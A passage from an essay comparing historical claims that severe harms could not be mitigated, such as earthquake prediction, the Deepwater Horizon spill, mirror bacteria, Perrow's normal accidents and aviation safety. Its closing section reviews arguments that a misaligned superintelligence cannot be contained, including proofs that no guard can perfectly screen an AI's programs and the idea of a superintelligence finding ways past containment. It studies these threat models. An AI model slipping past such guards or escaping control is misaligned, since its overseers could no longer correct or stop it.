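The most famous success was also doubtful. Chinese seismologists said they had predicted the Haicheng earthquake of February 1975 and that very few people had died, but an official publication in 1988 put the death toll at 1,328. Residents had also felt many small tremors for a day beforehand, which may have persuaded some to leave. The following year, an earthquake that nobody predicted killed at least 240,000 people in Tangshan.

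Geller and colleagues asked whether prediction was "inherently impossible or just fiendishly difficult" and answered that in practice it didn't matter. Their physical argument suggested that prediction was impossible but did not prove it, because it relied on a particular theory of how faults behave. They recommended against spending heavily on monitoring possible warning signs, which depended only on the weaker claim that success was very unlikely.

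In *Cannot Earthquakes Be Predicted?*, the seismologist Max Wyss objected to the original statement, likening it to experts' claims that Columbus could not reach India by sailing west. This was a poor comparison, because Columbus did not reach India. Kagan, who had signed the statement, made a more useful concession in *Are Earthquakes Predictable?* (1997), writing that the answer depended on what one meant by prediction. Seismologists can estimate the chance of a large earthquake in a region over the next 30 years, but people cannot use that estimate to know when to leave home.

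The claim still stands in 2026. In the 1980s, American seismologists forecast a moderate earthquake at Parkfield, California, by 1993 and surrounded the fault with instruments. The earthquake came in 2004, with no clear warning signs. In 2023, Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet reported that satellite positioning data from 90 large earthquakes showed faults starting to slip about two hours before the earthquakes. Other researchers soon found that the signal mostly disappeared when they removed errors shared by neighbouring stations.

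Geller and colleagues thought earthquake deaths could be prevented. They wanted seismologists to estimate how strongly the ground would shake, so that engineers could design buildings to withstand it. Japan tightened its building rules in 1981 and again in 2000. After strong earthquakes hit the town of Mashiki in 2016, surveyors found that 28% of wooden buildings from before 1981 had collapsed, compared with 9% of those from 1981 to 2000 and 2% of newer ones. Wood weakens with age, so the rules may not explain the whole difference, but the difference is large for buildings in the same town. Rules like these work only if builders follow them. Turkey also had modern rules, but officials often failed to enforce them, and more than 50,000 people died there in the earthquakes of February 2023.

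Early warning systems also help without predicting anything. An earthquake sends out fast, weak waves followed by slower, more destructive ones, which travel at about 3.5 kilometres a second. Sensors near the source detect the first waves and send an alert that outruns the second. If this takes eight seconds, a town *D* kilometres from the source gets a warning, in seconds, of:

*D*/3.5 − 8

A town 100 kilometres from an earthquake gets about 20 seconds of warning, which is enough time to get under a table or stop a lift. A town within 28 kilometres, where the shaking is often worst, gets none. In 2011, a sensor on Japan's coast triggered the brakes on bullet trains before the strongest shaking reached them, and no passenger on those trains died. Nobody has reliably counted the lives such alerts have saved, but they are probably far fewer than strong buildings have saved.

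### The plan for a spill in the Gulf

BP claimed in its 2009 plan for oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico that it and its contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day. The government approved the plan, even though it listed walruses, which do not live in the Gulf, among the local wildlife. On 20 April 2010, a BP well blew out under the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers. The blowout preventer, a device on the seabed that should have sealed the well, failed.

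The well was about 1,500 metres down. The plan relied largely on skimmers, boats and machines that collect oil from the water, to deal with surface oil. Government scientists estimated that 4.9 million barrels escaped from the well and that skimmers collected about 3%. That 3% is roughly 150,000 barrels in nearly three months, less than a third of what the plan had promised for a single day. Planners had rated skimmers mainly by how much liquid they could pump, but oil at sea spreads into thin, scattered patches.

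The plan offered little for stopping the oil at its source except a relief well, which takes months to drill. Engineers had to invent other methods during the emergency:

- In late April and early May, they used underwater robots to try to close the blowout preventer, without success.
- In early May, they lowered a 100-ton steel dome over the main leak. Gas and cold water formed an icy slush that clogged it.
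- In mid-May, they pushed a tube into the broken pipe and collected a small share of the oil.
- In late May, they pumped heavy mud into the well, along with golf balls and shredded rubber, but the oil pushed it back out.
- In June, they fitted a looser cap that sent part of the oil to ships on the surface.
- On 15 July, 87 days after the blowout began, they closed a tight new cap and the flow stopped.

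In January 2011, the Oil Spill Commission, which President Obama had set up, concluded that the Deepwater Horizon blowout was preventable. Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report* quotes the commission's finding that neither industry nor government was adequately prepared for the risks of deep drilling, but that they could be and had to be. In testimony to Congress, the commission estimated the economic losses at tens of billions of dollars.

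Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) summarises two papers by the commission's staff. The staff found that companies and the government had invested too little in containment technology, but praised the engineers' work once the spill had begun. Bob Graham, one of the commission's chairmen, attributed the neglect to impressive technical advances, which he told National Geographic (2011) had "lulled" people into expecting success. The Atomic Energy Commission had similarly neglected containment when it assumed that reactors would not melt.

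The failure showed that BP's promise could not be relied on, but it did not show that deepwater blowouts were impossible to contain. The final cap worked, and engineers could have built one before the accident. Oil companies now keep such caps ready on the Gulf coast and have practised lowering one to the seabed, although no deepwater blowout there has yet tested them. According to ARCUS, an Arctic research organisation, the commission recommended that companies demonstrate the technical ability to contain a spill in the Arctic before drilling there.

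### A warning nobody can safely test

Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, mirror images of each other. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. None exists, and none could evolve from ordinary bacteria, but scientists might eventually build one. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that this is 10 to 30 years away.

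In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) against building mirror bacteria. They explained that immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might multiply inside people, animals and plants almost unopposed. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria could also live on nutrients that have no left-handed or right-handed form.

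Adamala and colleagues considered whether scientists could limit the harm by making mirror bacteria depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature. Mistakes or evolution might defeat this safeguard, and even if it held, someone else could fairly easily engineer a version without it. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but the group thought countermeasures were "very unlikely to be sufficient" to stop the spread, because nobody could deploy them across all the world's ecosystems. They therefore asked that nobody build mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to support attempts. They did not want to stop research on individual mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs.

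This claim left room for some treatments to work. Chemists can make mirror images of existing antibiotics, which should kill mirror bacteria. Mice have also produced antibodies against fragments of mirror protein attached to an ordinary protein. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) judged that medical countermeasures for people would be extremely difficult to develop and deploy, and that protecting every affected species would probably be impossible.

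Some scientists doubt that the danger is so great. The biotechnologist Andy Ellington told Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, that it was about "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Others note that some sugars on the surface of ordinary germs already come in both forms, and the immune system can recognise them. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, give the similar example of an experimental vaccine that produced antibodies against the outer coat of the anthrax bacterium, which consists of right-handed amino acids. But they doubt that this part of the immune system alone would be enough, and still conclude that the risks far outweigh the benefits.

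A second dispute is about whether mirror bacteria could find enough food. The 2026 preprint *Ecological constraints to mirror life* used mathematical models to argue that lack of food and competition would strongly limit their spread. Six scientists who had helped write the technical report behind the original warning objected that this result came mostly from models in which mirror bacteria died as fast as ordinary ones (Agashe, Binder and colleagues, 2026, *Comment on "Ecological constraints to mirror life"*).

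Suppose that the ordinary bacteria in a pond divide as fast as they die, so their numbers stay steady. A mirror strain that divides half as fast will still spread if more than half of those deaths come from enemies that cannot harm it. When the preprint's models included such enemies, mirror bacteria could often invade. Whether they could do so in real ponds, soils and bodies therefore depends on how much of the death rate there comes from these enemies. Scientists can measure that share without building anything dangerous. *Microbial Primer* suggests another safe test, measuring how well ordinary bacteria grow on mirror nutrients.

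No experiment of this kind can fully settle whether the warning is right, and releasing a mirror bacterium to find out would risk causing the harm it describes. The warning is therefore harder to refute than the claims about smallpox or car crashes, where people could try a measure and count the deaths. But some of the 38 people who gave the warning had hoped to build mirror bacteria themselves, so they had something to lose by giving it.

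*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that by February 2026, several American funders had refused to pay for attempts to create mirror life, and UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended a worldwide moratorium. The scientists who had warned about mirror life did not believe anyone was still trying to build a mirror bacterium.

Zhu (2025), whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, agrees that nobody should create dangerous organisms but thinks it is too early to restrict basic research. His team took nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and nobody has yet assembled even an ordinary living cell from its parts. He proposes treating the first assembly of an ordinary cell as a checkpoint, which would leave time to write rules before anyone could build a mirror cell. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) reject this kind of waiting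 in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. They see few reliable early warning signs and fear that containment could become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

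## What separated the claims that failed from those that held?

The warning about mirror bacteria is two years old, so it is too early to tell whether it will fail, as Dubos's doubts about smallpox did, or hold, as Brodie's about atomic bombs have. Most of the other claims are old enough to compare. The table gives each claim's grade (impossible, not practicable or not guaranteed) and the number of years before the harm fell by about half in at least one place. BP's promise is listed last because, unlike the others, it was a claim that mitigation would work.

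| Claim | Grade | Outcome | Years to a large reduction | Harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery without pain is a chimera (Velpeau, 1839) | Not practicable | Overturned | 7, though nobody counted | Early failures with ether |
| Lifeboats for all are impractical (Chalmers, 1912) | Not practicable | Overturned | No count | Ships that sink fast or lean over |
| People will defeat smallpox eradication (Dubos, 1965) | Not practicable | Overturned | 12 | Virus in laboratories |
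| Poor countries often cannot treat resistant tuberculosis (WHO, 1996) | Not practicable | Overturned | 7, in Lima | About 150,000 deaths a year |
| Large-scale HIV treatment will not work in Africa (Natsios, 2001) | Not practicable | Overturned | About 7 | About 630,000 deaths a year worldwide |
| Central-line infections are inevitable (common belief) | Impossible | Overturned | Start unknown | Rates rose by almost half in 2020 |
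| Nobody can prevent cot death (American Academy of Pediatrics, 1972) | Impossible | Overturned | About 20 | About 3,700 sudden infant deaths a year in the US |
| People stopped at a bridge will die elsewhere (popular view, 1970s) | Impossible | Overturned | About 45, at the Golden Gate | Suicides away from bridges |
| Any head-on crash at 40 mph causes severe injuries (US court, 1974) | Impossible | Overturned | More than 20 | Crashes at higher speeds |
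| Nothing can protect a town from bombers (Baldwin, 1932) | Impossible | Overturned by day only | 8, by day | Nuclear attack |
| Containment may fail if a core melts (Ergen, 1967) | Not guaranteed | Right | 12, to a building that held | Leaks like Fukushima's |
| No car can be crashproof (Gordon, 1961) | Not guaranteed | Stands | At most 51 | About 39,300 US road deaths in 2024 |
| Car design can do little in very violent crashes (Stonex, mid-1960s) | Impossible | Stands at high speeds | None yet | Most such crashes |
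| Malaria eradication is out of reach (Candau, 1969) | Not practicable | Stands | About 55, without eradication | About 610,000 deaths a year |
| No defence will stop enough atomic bombs (Brodie, 1946) | Not practicable | Stands | None | A city for each missile |
| Nobody could trust a missile shield (Parnas, 1985) | Not guaranteed | Stands | None | The same |
| No program can detect every virus (Cohen, 1987) | Not guaranteed (proved) | Stands | No consistent count | Attacks costing up to billions of pounds |
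| Doctors cannot reliably cure rabies after symptoms (medical consensus) | Not practicable | Stands | None | About 59,000 deaths a year |
| Nobody can predict earthquakes (Geller and colleagues, 1997) | Impossible | Stands | None from prediction | More than 50,000 deaths in Turkey in 2023 |
| Countermeasures would not stop mirror bacteria (Adamala and colleagues, 2024) | Not practicable | Untested | Not applicable | None so far |
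| *Promise:* BP can recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day (2009) | Not a futility claim | Failed in 2010 | Not applicable | 4.9 million barrels escaped |

Leaving out BP, nine of the 20 claims turned out false and nine stand, if we count Ergen's, which was about what was known in 1967. Some entries are rough. The HIV figure, for instance, marks the halving of adult deaths in nine African countries by 2008, but treatment explains only part of that fall.

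### Five explanations for the mistakes

Demanding perfection does little to explain why nine claims failed, because it fits the nine that held just as well. All four claims that safety was "not guaranteed" still stand, so people who demanded perfection tended to be right about the facts. Any mistakes they made were in their conclusions, as with Gordon's about safety rules for cars. Parnas held the missile shield to a similar standard with better reason, since one missile could destroy a city.

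Confusing prevention with mitigation explains why people neglected mitigation better than it explains why they wrongly called it impossible. Car makers before 1966, the Atomic Energy Commission and the oil industry in the Gulf all relied on preventing accidents and were poorly prepared for the ones that happened. People whose claims have held up usually distinguished between the stages of a harm. Doctors who consider rabies incurable after the first symptom still vaccinate patients after a bite, and Geller and colleagues, who argued that earthquakes cannot be predicted, still wanted stronger buildings. A claim about one stage is also more likely to be right than a claim about a whole harm, although the American court of 1974 was wrong about a single type of crash at a single speed.

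Missing data explains a few of the mistakes. Nobody had tested the claim about the Golden Gate Bridge before Seiden did, and Natsios offered no evidence about how African patients took their drugs. More often the data existed and nobody used it. Two studies of babies' sleeping positions were available by 1970, and the Swedish study of seat belts came out years before the Volkswagen judgment. A lack of data can also justify pessimism. Seismologists cannot predict earthquakes partly because they cannot measure the rock along a fault in enough detail.

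Self-interest does not reliably separate the claims that failed from those that held. Commercial or budget interests are easy to find behind the claims about cars, lifeboats and tuberculosis, but nobody made money by calling cot death unpreventable. Interests can just as easily produce false optimism, as they did at BP. Warnings that go against the speaker's own interests may be more informative. Parnas, who gave up his place on the missile-defence panel, and Downs, who lost his malaria project after warning that adobe walls broke down DDT, were both right. Some of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had hoped to build them. These cases are too few to establish a rule, but such warnings deserve more weight than warnings from people who stood to gain.

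Finally, Candau expected smallpox eradication to fail because malaria eradication was failing, but smallpox, unlike malaria, was never spread by mosquitoes. Arguing from past failure is sound if whatever caused the earlier failures is still there. Doctors doubt the Milwaukee protocol for rabies because it has failed at least 53 times, and drugs still do not reach a rabies patient's brain in large enough amounts. Geller and colleagues also argued from past failure, pointing to decades of useless warning signs.

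### What the successes had in common

Most of the successes were against harms that people could survive and study. Engineers had thousands of crashes to learn from, and smallpox officials asked after each outbreak how they had missed it. But studying failures helps only if they leave evidence that people can use next time. Seismologists have recorded enormous numbers of earthquakes, and most people survive most of them, yet nobody has found a reliable warning sign.

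Mitigation was also easier when the hazard stayed the same while people learned about it. The physics of a crash did not change between 1960 and 1990, but mosquitoes became resistant to DDT. Daylight bombing is an exception, because the Germans could adapt and still lost. They lost aircraft and crews in each failed raid, so they could not keep experimenting for long. Malware authors lose almost nothing when an attack fails, so they have kept experimenting.

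Warning time is useful only if someone needs to act and has the means to do so. The rabies virus usually takes weeks to reach the brain, and that delay has saved many lives. The *Titanic* also sank slowly, but most of those on board died, largely because there were too few lifeboats. An airbag works in a fraction of a second, without any warning a driver could use, because nobody has to do anything.

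Many failures to prevent harm were tolerable because each one did limited damage. A V-1 that got through killed 2.5 people on average, and few car crashes kill more than that. Smallpox had no such limit, since a single traveller could start an epidemic in another country, but it spread slowly enough for the response to keep up. Each round of infection took about two weeks, and a containment team could often reach a village before the next round was far advanced.

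Independent safeguards are harder to achieve than they look. On 24 June 1982, a British Airways jumbo jet flew into volcanic ash near Java and all four engines stopped. Suppose that each engine fails once in 10,000 flights, independently of the others. All four would then fail together once in:

10,000⁴ = 10¹⁶ flights

At today's traffic, independent failures would stop all four of an aircraft's engines about once in 260 million years, but volcanic ash stopped all four within minutes. The crew glided out of the cloud, restarted the engines and landed safely. John Downer, who studies how engineers and regulators judge reliability, uses aviation in *When Failure is an Option* (2009) to argue that assumptions about backup systems lead to imperfect predictions. Legal Planet's *Japan's Nuclear Reactors, Risk Assessment & Accident Theory* (2011) attributed the Fukushima accident more to a lack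 of independent safety systems than to a failure to imagine an earthquake and a tsunami together.

Yet several successes had only one safeguard. For example, telling parents to put babies to sleep on their backs prevented many cot deaths. Independent safeguards matter most when a single failure is intolerable. With cot death, a partial reduction was well worth having, and a baby who died despite the advice did not endanger other babies.

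People often also needed the authority to act. Nurses in Michigan could stop a doctor who skipped a step, and governments could require lifeboats. But gas suicides in Britain fell without anyone using authority to prevent them, because the industry changed fuels mainly to save money. And when doctors mistakenly told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, their authority made the mistake deadlier.

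None of the six conditions was therefore necessary in every case or enough on its own. The exceptions suggest that one condition can make up for the lack of another. Automatic protection made up for the lack of warning in car crashes, and slow spread made up for the lack of any limit on smallpox. Defence against a large nuclear attack is so difficult because almost every condition is missing. The enemy adapts, the missiles arrive within about half an hour, each can destroy a city, and nobody can learn from a series of earlier attacks.

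### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that for some systems no set of safeguards would be enough. He developed the theory from his 1979 paper about Three Mile Island and set it out in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. The theory depends on two properties. A system is *interactively complex* if its parts can affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot quickly understand. It is *tightly coupled* if a change in one part rapidly affects others, leaving little time or slack to recover.

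Complexity and tight coupling are each manageable alone. A university is complex, but a problem in one department rarely disrupts the others before somebody can fix it. A simple production line may be tightly coupled, but when it breaks down the workers can usually see why. In a system with both properties, two small failures can combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anybody understands them. Perrow's starting example was Three Mile Island, with its stuck valve and misleading instruments. He thought such accidents were bound to happen eventually, and that extra safety devices created new ways to fail by making systems more complex. He concluded that people should perhaps abandon such a system if an accident could be catastrophic.

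In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) recalled that in 1984 he had expected a major nuclear disaster within ten years. The Chernobyl disaster happened two years later. But he did not count Chernobyl or Fukushima as a normal accident, which he defined as one "where everyone tries very hard to play safe" and the system fails anyway. By then, Fukushima's operator, TEPCO, had admitted ignoring warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. In 2011, Perrow's article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had used Fukushima to illustrate the kind of disaster that normal accidents cause.

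His change of mind suggests that the theory is hard to test. Disaster investigators nearly always find that somebody ignored a warning or cut a corner, so by Perrow's strict definition few disasters are normal accidents and most were preventable. His advice about dangerous systems could still be right, because a plant that is safe only under careful management is dangerous if we can't rely on its managers to be careful. But this argument is about people and power and has little to do with complexity.

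In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, the safety engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argued that Perrow was too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, meaning duplicate parts and added protective devices. They agreed that these can backfire, as the loose zirconium did in the Fermi reactor. But engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, or shape two plugs so that nobody can connect them wrongly, and such changes often make a system simpler. Designers also don't have to foresee every accident. A ship can carry lifeboats even if nobody has listed all the ways it might sink, and Latter made the same point about containing a melted core.

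Perrow himself recommended building systems from separate modules, so that a failure in one does not spread and engineers can test each alone. He and his critics therefore agree on much of the remedy. They disagree about how many dangerous systems people can divide this way, and whether owners who profit from speed and size will want to divide them.

### The organisations that seemed to manage it

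In the 1980s, a group of researchers in California studied organisations that seemed to defy Perrow's theory. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts accepted that the idea of normal accidents appeared well founded, but they had found three organisations that did complex, dangerous work every day with very few serious errors: American air traffic control, the managers of an electricity grid, and flight crews on US Navy aircraft carriers. Most organisations learn by trial and error, but in these, as *Organizing for Reliability* puts it, "the first error was the last trial", which was partly why they interested the researchers.

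The group became known as the high-reliability school. According to the political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), its members believed that well-designed organisations "can compensate for well-known human frailties". The school named four main ways to do this. Leaders give safety as much priority as performance, and everyone agrees on this. People on the spot can make decisions, within a strong shared culture. The organisation studies its accidents and near misses. It also has backups for both equipment and people.

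Dulac and colleagues replied that these organisations were not the kind Perrow had in mind. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit what passes between them and keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct mistakes. This is loose coupling, and its success supports Perrow's argument. The school's researchers had also watched the carriers in peacetime, when crews could cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. By the school's own account, the people in these organisations knew almost everything technical about their work.

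The Space Shuttle, by contrast, had more than 4,000 critical components, each of which could destroy the vehicle if it failed along with any backup. At any time, over 3,000 waivers let NASA fly with problems it had not fully resolved. Before a piece of foam fatally damaged *Columbia* in 2003, engineers had known for two decades that foam broke off the fuel tank during launch, but they did not fully understand why. Telling NASA's managers to put safety first would not have helped them identify which of the 3,000 problems to fix.

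### Sagan and the bear at Duluth

American nuclear weapons looked like a better example for the high-reliability school. The forces that handled them were disciplined, had many backups, and had never set off a weapon by accident or started a war by mistake. *The Limits of Safety* (Sagan, 1993) used formerly secret archives to test both theories against this record, including the Cuban missile crisis, false alarms at the air-defence command NORAD, and a bomber crash in Greenland.

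On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, mistaking it for an intruder, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

The crash in Greenland is a clearer example of a safeguard creating a new danger. The Air Force kept a B-52 flying near its early-warning radar at Thule so that, if the radar went silent, commanders could find out whether the Soviets had destroyed it or communications had failed. In January 1968, the B-52 on this duty caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion. If there had been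 one, headquarters might have lost contact with the radar and the aircraft at the same moment, as it would have in a Soviet attack.

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted this history better. Learning from mistakes is one of the high-reliability school's main remedies, but he found that secrecy and fear of blame had kept the armed forces from doing it. The school's supporters can reply that none of these incidents led to a nuclear explosion or a war, sometimes because a safeguard worked. Near misses alone are not enough to show which reading is right, because nobody knows how much each outcome depended on luck.

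The absence of a nuclear war does not settle the matter either. About 77 years have passed since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. If the chance of an accidental war had been 1% every year, the chance of getting through all 77 would have been:

0.99^77 ≈ 0.46

If the risk had been 4% a year, the probability of a peaceful record would have been about 0.04. The record is good evidence against a risk that high, but hardly any against a risk of 1% a year, which would still be alarming. Sagan's later advice amounts to loosening the coupling. In *On the Brink*, he argued that no nuclear policy required the United States to keep more than a thousand weapons on a hair trigger.

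### One fatal accident in 5.6 million flights

Perrow included aircraft among his complex, tightly coupled systems, and there is far more data on them than on nuclear weapons. Commercial aeroplanes had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, or roughly one for every million miles flown, according to Downer (2017) in *Close Calls*. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. If those flights averaged 1,000 miles, the 1929 rate would have produced about 39,000 fatal accidents.

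The rate of fatal accidents is still falling, from one in 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one in 5.6 million in 2021–2025. The rate for all accidents, including those that only damage the aircraft, has nearly levelled off, averaging 1.31 per million flights over the past ten years and 1.27 over the past five, according to IATA. The real trend may be slightly better, because IATA counts any accident that does more than $1 million of damage and has not raised that threshold for inflation since 2005.

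These figures weaken Perrow's advice, though they do not refute his claim that accidents were inevitable, since he did not say how often they would happen. Whether people should give up a dangerous system depends on how often it fails and how much harm each failure does, and most people will accept one fatal accident in 5.6 million flights. In 2025 two crashes caused more than three-quarters of the 394 deaths on board, and the harm from even the worse one, Air India flight 171, could not spread beyond the aircraft and the place where it fell.

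The high-reliability school can claim aviation as a success, but aviation became reliable by learning from failures, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to avoid errors from the start. Downer estimates in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that the critical systems of a jetliner go more than a billion hours between catastrophic failures. No test could establish that figure in advance, because a thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 114 years to log a billion hours. Engineers achieved this reliability by investigating crashes and near misses for decades, and by changing their designs slowly enough for old lessons to stay relevant.

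Even so, they could not foresee everything. In 1988 a large part of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines jet in flight, killing a flight attendant. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a disaster*, used this accident to argue that some failures do not come from anyone's error, because engineers can hold reasonable beliefs, based on good tests, that turn out to be wrong. The door plug that blew out of a Boeing 737 in January 2024 was a more ordinary failure, because the bolts meant to hold it were missing. Downer took it as a sign that Boeing was losing the habits that had made its aircraft so reliable.

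Learning from accidents is also incomplete. IATA found that governments had properly completed only 63% of the accident reports due for 2019 to 2023. In Africa the share was 19%, and African airlines have the world's highest accident rate. Poverty could explain both the low share and the high accident rate, so together they are only weak evidence that the missing reports caused deaths.

### Would the upheld claims have made the list?

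Aviation's figures cover nearly every flight, but nobody keeps a comparable record of claims that severe harms could not be mitigated. People mostly remember the claims that turned out wrong, such as Velpeau's.

An invented example shows how much this selection effect could matter. Suppose that a historian's list contains 10 overturned claims and 2 that held up. It looks as if 83% of such claims are false. Now suppose that an overturned claim is five times as likely to be recorded as an upheld one, with chances of 50% and 10%. The number of claims that people originally made would then be about:

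overturned: 10 / 0.5 = 20

upheld: 2 / 0.1 = 20

So only half of the original claims were false. That share would be the same whatever the exact chances of being recorded, as long as overturned claims were five times as likely to be recorded as upheld ones. If they were only twice as likely, about 71% of the original claims would have been false, and if they were 20 times as likely, 20% would have been. Nobody has measured the real ratio. The short list adds to the uncertainty, since one more upheld claim would lower the estimate from 50% to 40%.

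The even split among the claims from Velpeau to Geller is no better an estimate, because anyone who looks for both kinds can choose how many of each to include. Some of the claims that have held may also be false but not yet disproved. The claim about earthquake prediction is 29 years old, while opponents of a barrier at the Golden Gate had about 45 years before a net proved them wrong. Failed promises are also a biased sample. BP's plan is notorious because its well blew out, and companies that never had a spill may have equally bad plans.

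### When nobody survives to keep a record

Some disasters would leave nobody to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this makes the past look safer than it was. Let *P* be the chance of a catastrophe in some long period, and *Q* the chance that humanity survives one. Among all the possible histories that end with people alive to look back, the share that contain a catastrophe is:

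*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, this comes to 0.05/0.55, or one in 11. Survivors would find a catastrophe in only one history in 11, although the true chance was one in two, which is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues were mainly concerned with natural hazards such as asteroids and huge volcanic eruptions, whose frequency scientists estimate partly from traces in the ground.

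In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas replied that survival is itself evidence that the risk is low, and that this cancels the bias. His argument can be illustrated with 1,000 imaginary inhabited planets. Half are dangerous, with a 50% chance of a giant eruption, and half are safer, with a 10% chance. Nine in ten eruptions kill everyone on the planet.

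| | Dangerous planets | Safer planets |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 500 | 500 |
| No eruption | 250 | 450 |
| Eruption, with survivors | 25 | 5 |
| Eruption, no survivors | 225 | 45 |

Of the 700 planets where geologists find no trace of an eruption, 250 (36%) are dangerous. Of the 30 where they do find a trace, 25 (83%) are dangerous. If eruptions never killed everybody, the first group would be the same, and geologists would find traces on 300 planets, of which 250 (still 83%) would be dangerous. So once geologists have checked the ground, their estimates of the danger don't depend on how deadly eruptions are.

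The bias appears only if they refuse to count their own survival as evidence because they could not have observed anything else. A geologist who did this would start from a 50% chance that her planet was dangerous, and finding no eruption would lower it only to 48%. But people survive on 455 of the safer planets and 275 of the dangerous ones, so she should start below 50%. Thomas expects some philosophers to disagree about how people should reason from the fact that they exist, but his reply seems right for estimating how often a hazard strikes.

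Lists of old claims that a harm could not be mitigated are subject to a selection effect, because historians usually find these claims after they know what happened. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and learns almost nothing about the diet from their long lives. He would learn a good deal if he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and they had all reached 100. A fairer test would take every such claim in, say, the medical journals of 1970 and follow each one to the present.

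Thomas's reply also leaves open whether people could mitigate a catastrophe that threatened everybody. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, but there were always survivors who could change their methods and try again. All of the successes, from ether to airbags, were against harms that allowed more than one attempt.

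## Why do some hold that controlling a misaligned AI is futile?

People who call it futile to control a misaligned AI are usually thinking of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field. Some rely on a mathematical proof that no safeguard can be perfect. Others argue that people would get only one attempt, or that control would have to last forever. Still others argue that safety work makes the eventual disaster worse. Most of these people conclude that nobody should build such a machine, and few recommend giving up.

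### A guard that must be right about every program

An ideal guard would examine each program an AI tries to run, block it if running it would harm people, and otherwise let it run. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proved that no guard can do this correctly for every program and input.

The proof closely resembles the one about virus detectors, with a harmful act in place of the infection. A perfect guard could be used to determine whether any program stops, which Turing had proved impossible.

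Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, made a wider case, which covers attempts to give an AI good motives as well as attempts to restrain it. He accepted that people can make AI safer, but not completely safe. He added that when humanity's existence is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Together, the two papers give this argument:

1. No procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people.
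2. A superintelligence could run any program and might meet any input.
3. So no guard can be certain of stopping a superintelligence whenever it is dangerous and only then.
4. One mistake could end humanity, so anything short of certainty is not enough.
5. So people cannot safely control a superintelligence.

Only step 1 is a theorem. Step 2 is an assumption that Alfonseca and colleagues added, step 3 is an inference from it, and step 4 is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Their result is about containment, while Yampolskiy claims that neither prevention nor mitigation can be complete. Both claim that safety is not guaranteed, which becomes a reason not to build the machine when combined with the judgement in step 4.

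Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, expressed step 4 with a rule from risk analysis. If an accident would kill *N* people, its acceptable frequency *F* satisfies:

*F* × *N*^α ≤ *k*, with α at least 1

If α is 1 and society tolerates an accident that kills 10 people once a century, then *k* is 0.1. An accident that killed all eight billion people would then be tolerable only once in 80 billion years. No test could show that a system was that safe. The rule is a convention about what people will accept, but it explains why a small chance of failure might matter more in an AI than in a car.

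The theorem by Alfonseca and colleagues rules out only the combination of perfect safety and full use of the machine. A guard that blocked every program would harm nobody, but they call a machine containable only if the guard also lets harmless programs run. They conceded that approximate methods could, at best, make the guard's error rate arbitrarily small, but never zero. They also noted that people use smartphones every day without proof that an app will not set off a nuclear war. They doubted that such confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, but computability theory does not settle whether it would be.

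Alfonseca told the reporter Yuan (2021) that one might as well ask whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. No one can, but a locked door stops most people, whatever they are planning. A superintelligence might find ways past the door that no person would, but that worry is practical rather than mathematical.

Yampolskiy deliberately studied the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He agreed that people can fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses, and left most cases in between for later work. He also argued that no AI can obey every order, because one told to "Disobey!" fails whatever it does. That is correct, but people don't need an AI to obey paradoxical orders. He has urged developers to build narrow tools instead of superintelligence, while Alfonseca and colleagues recommended no policy.

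### Programs built to be checked

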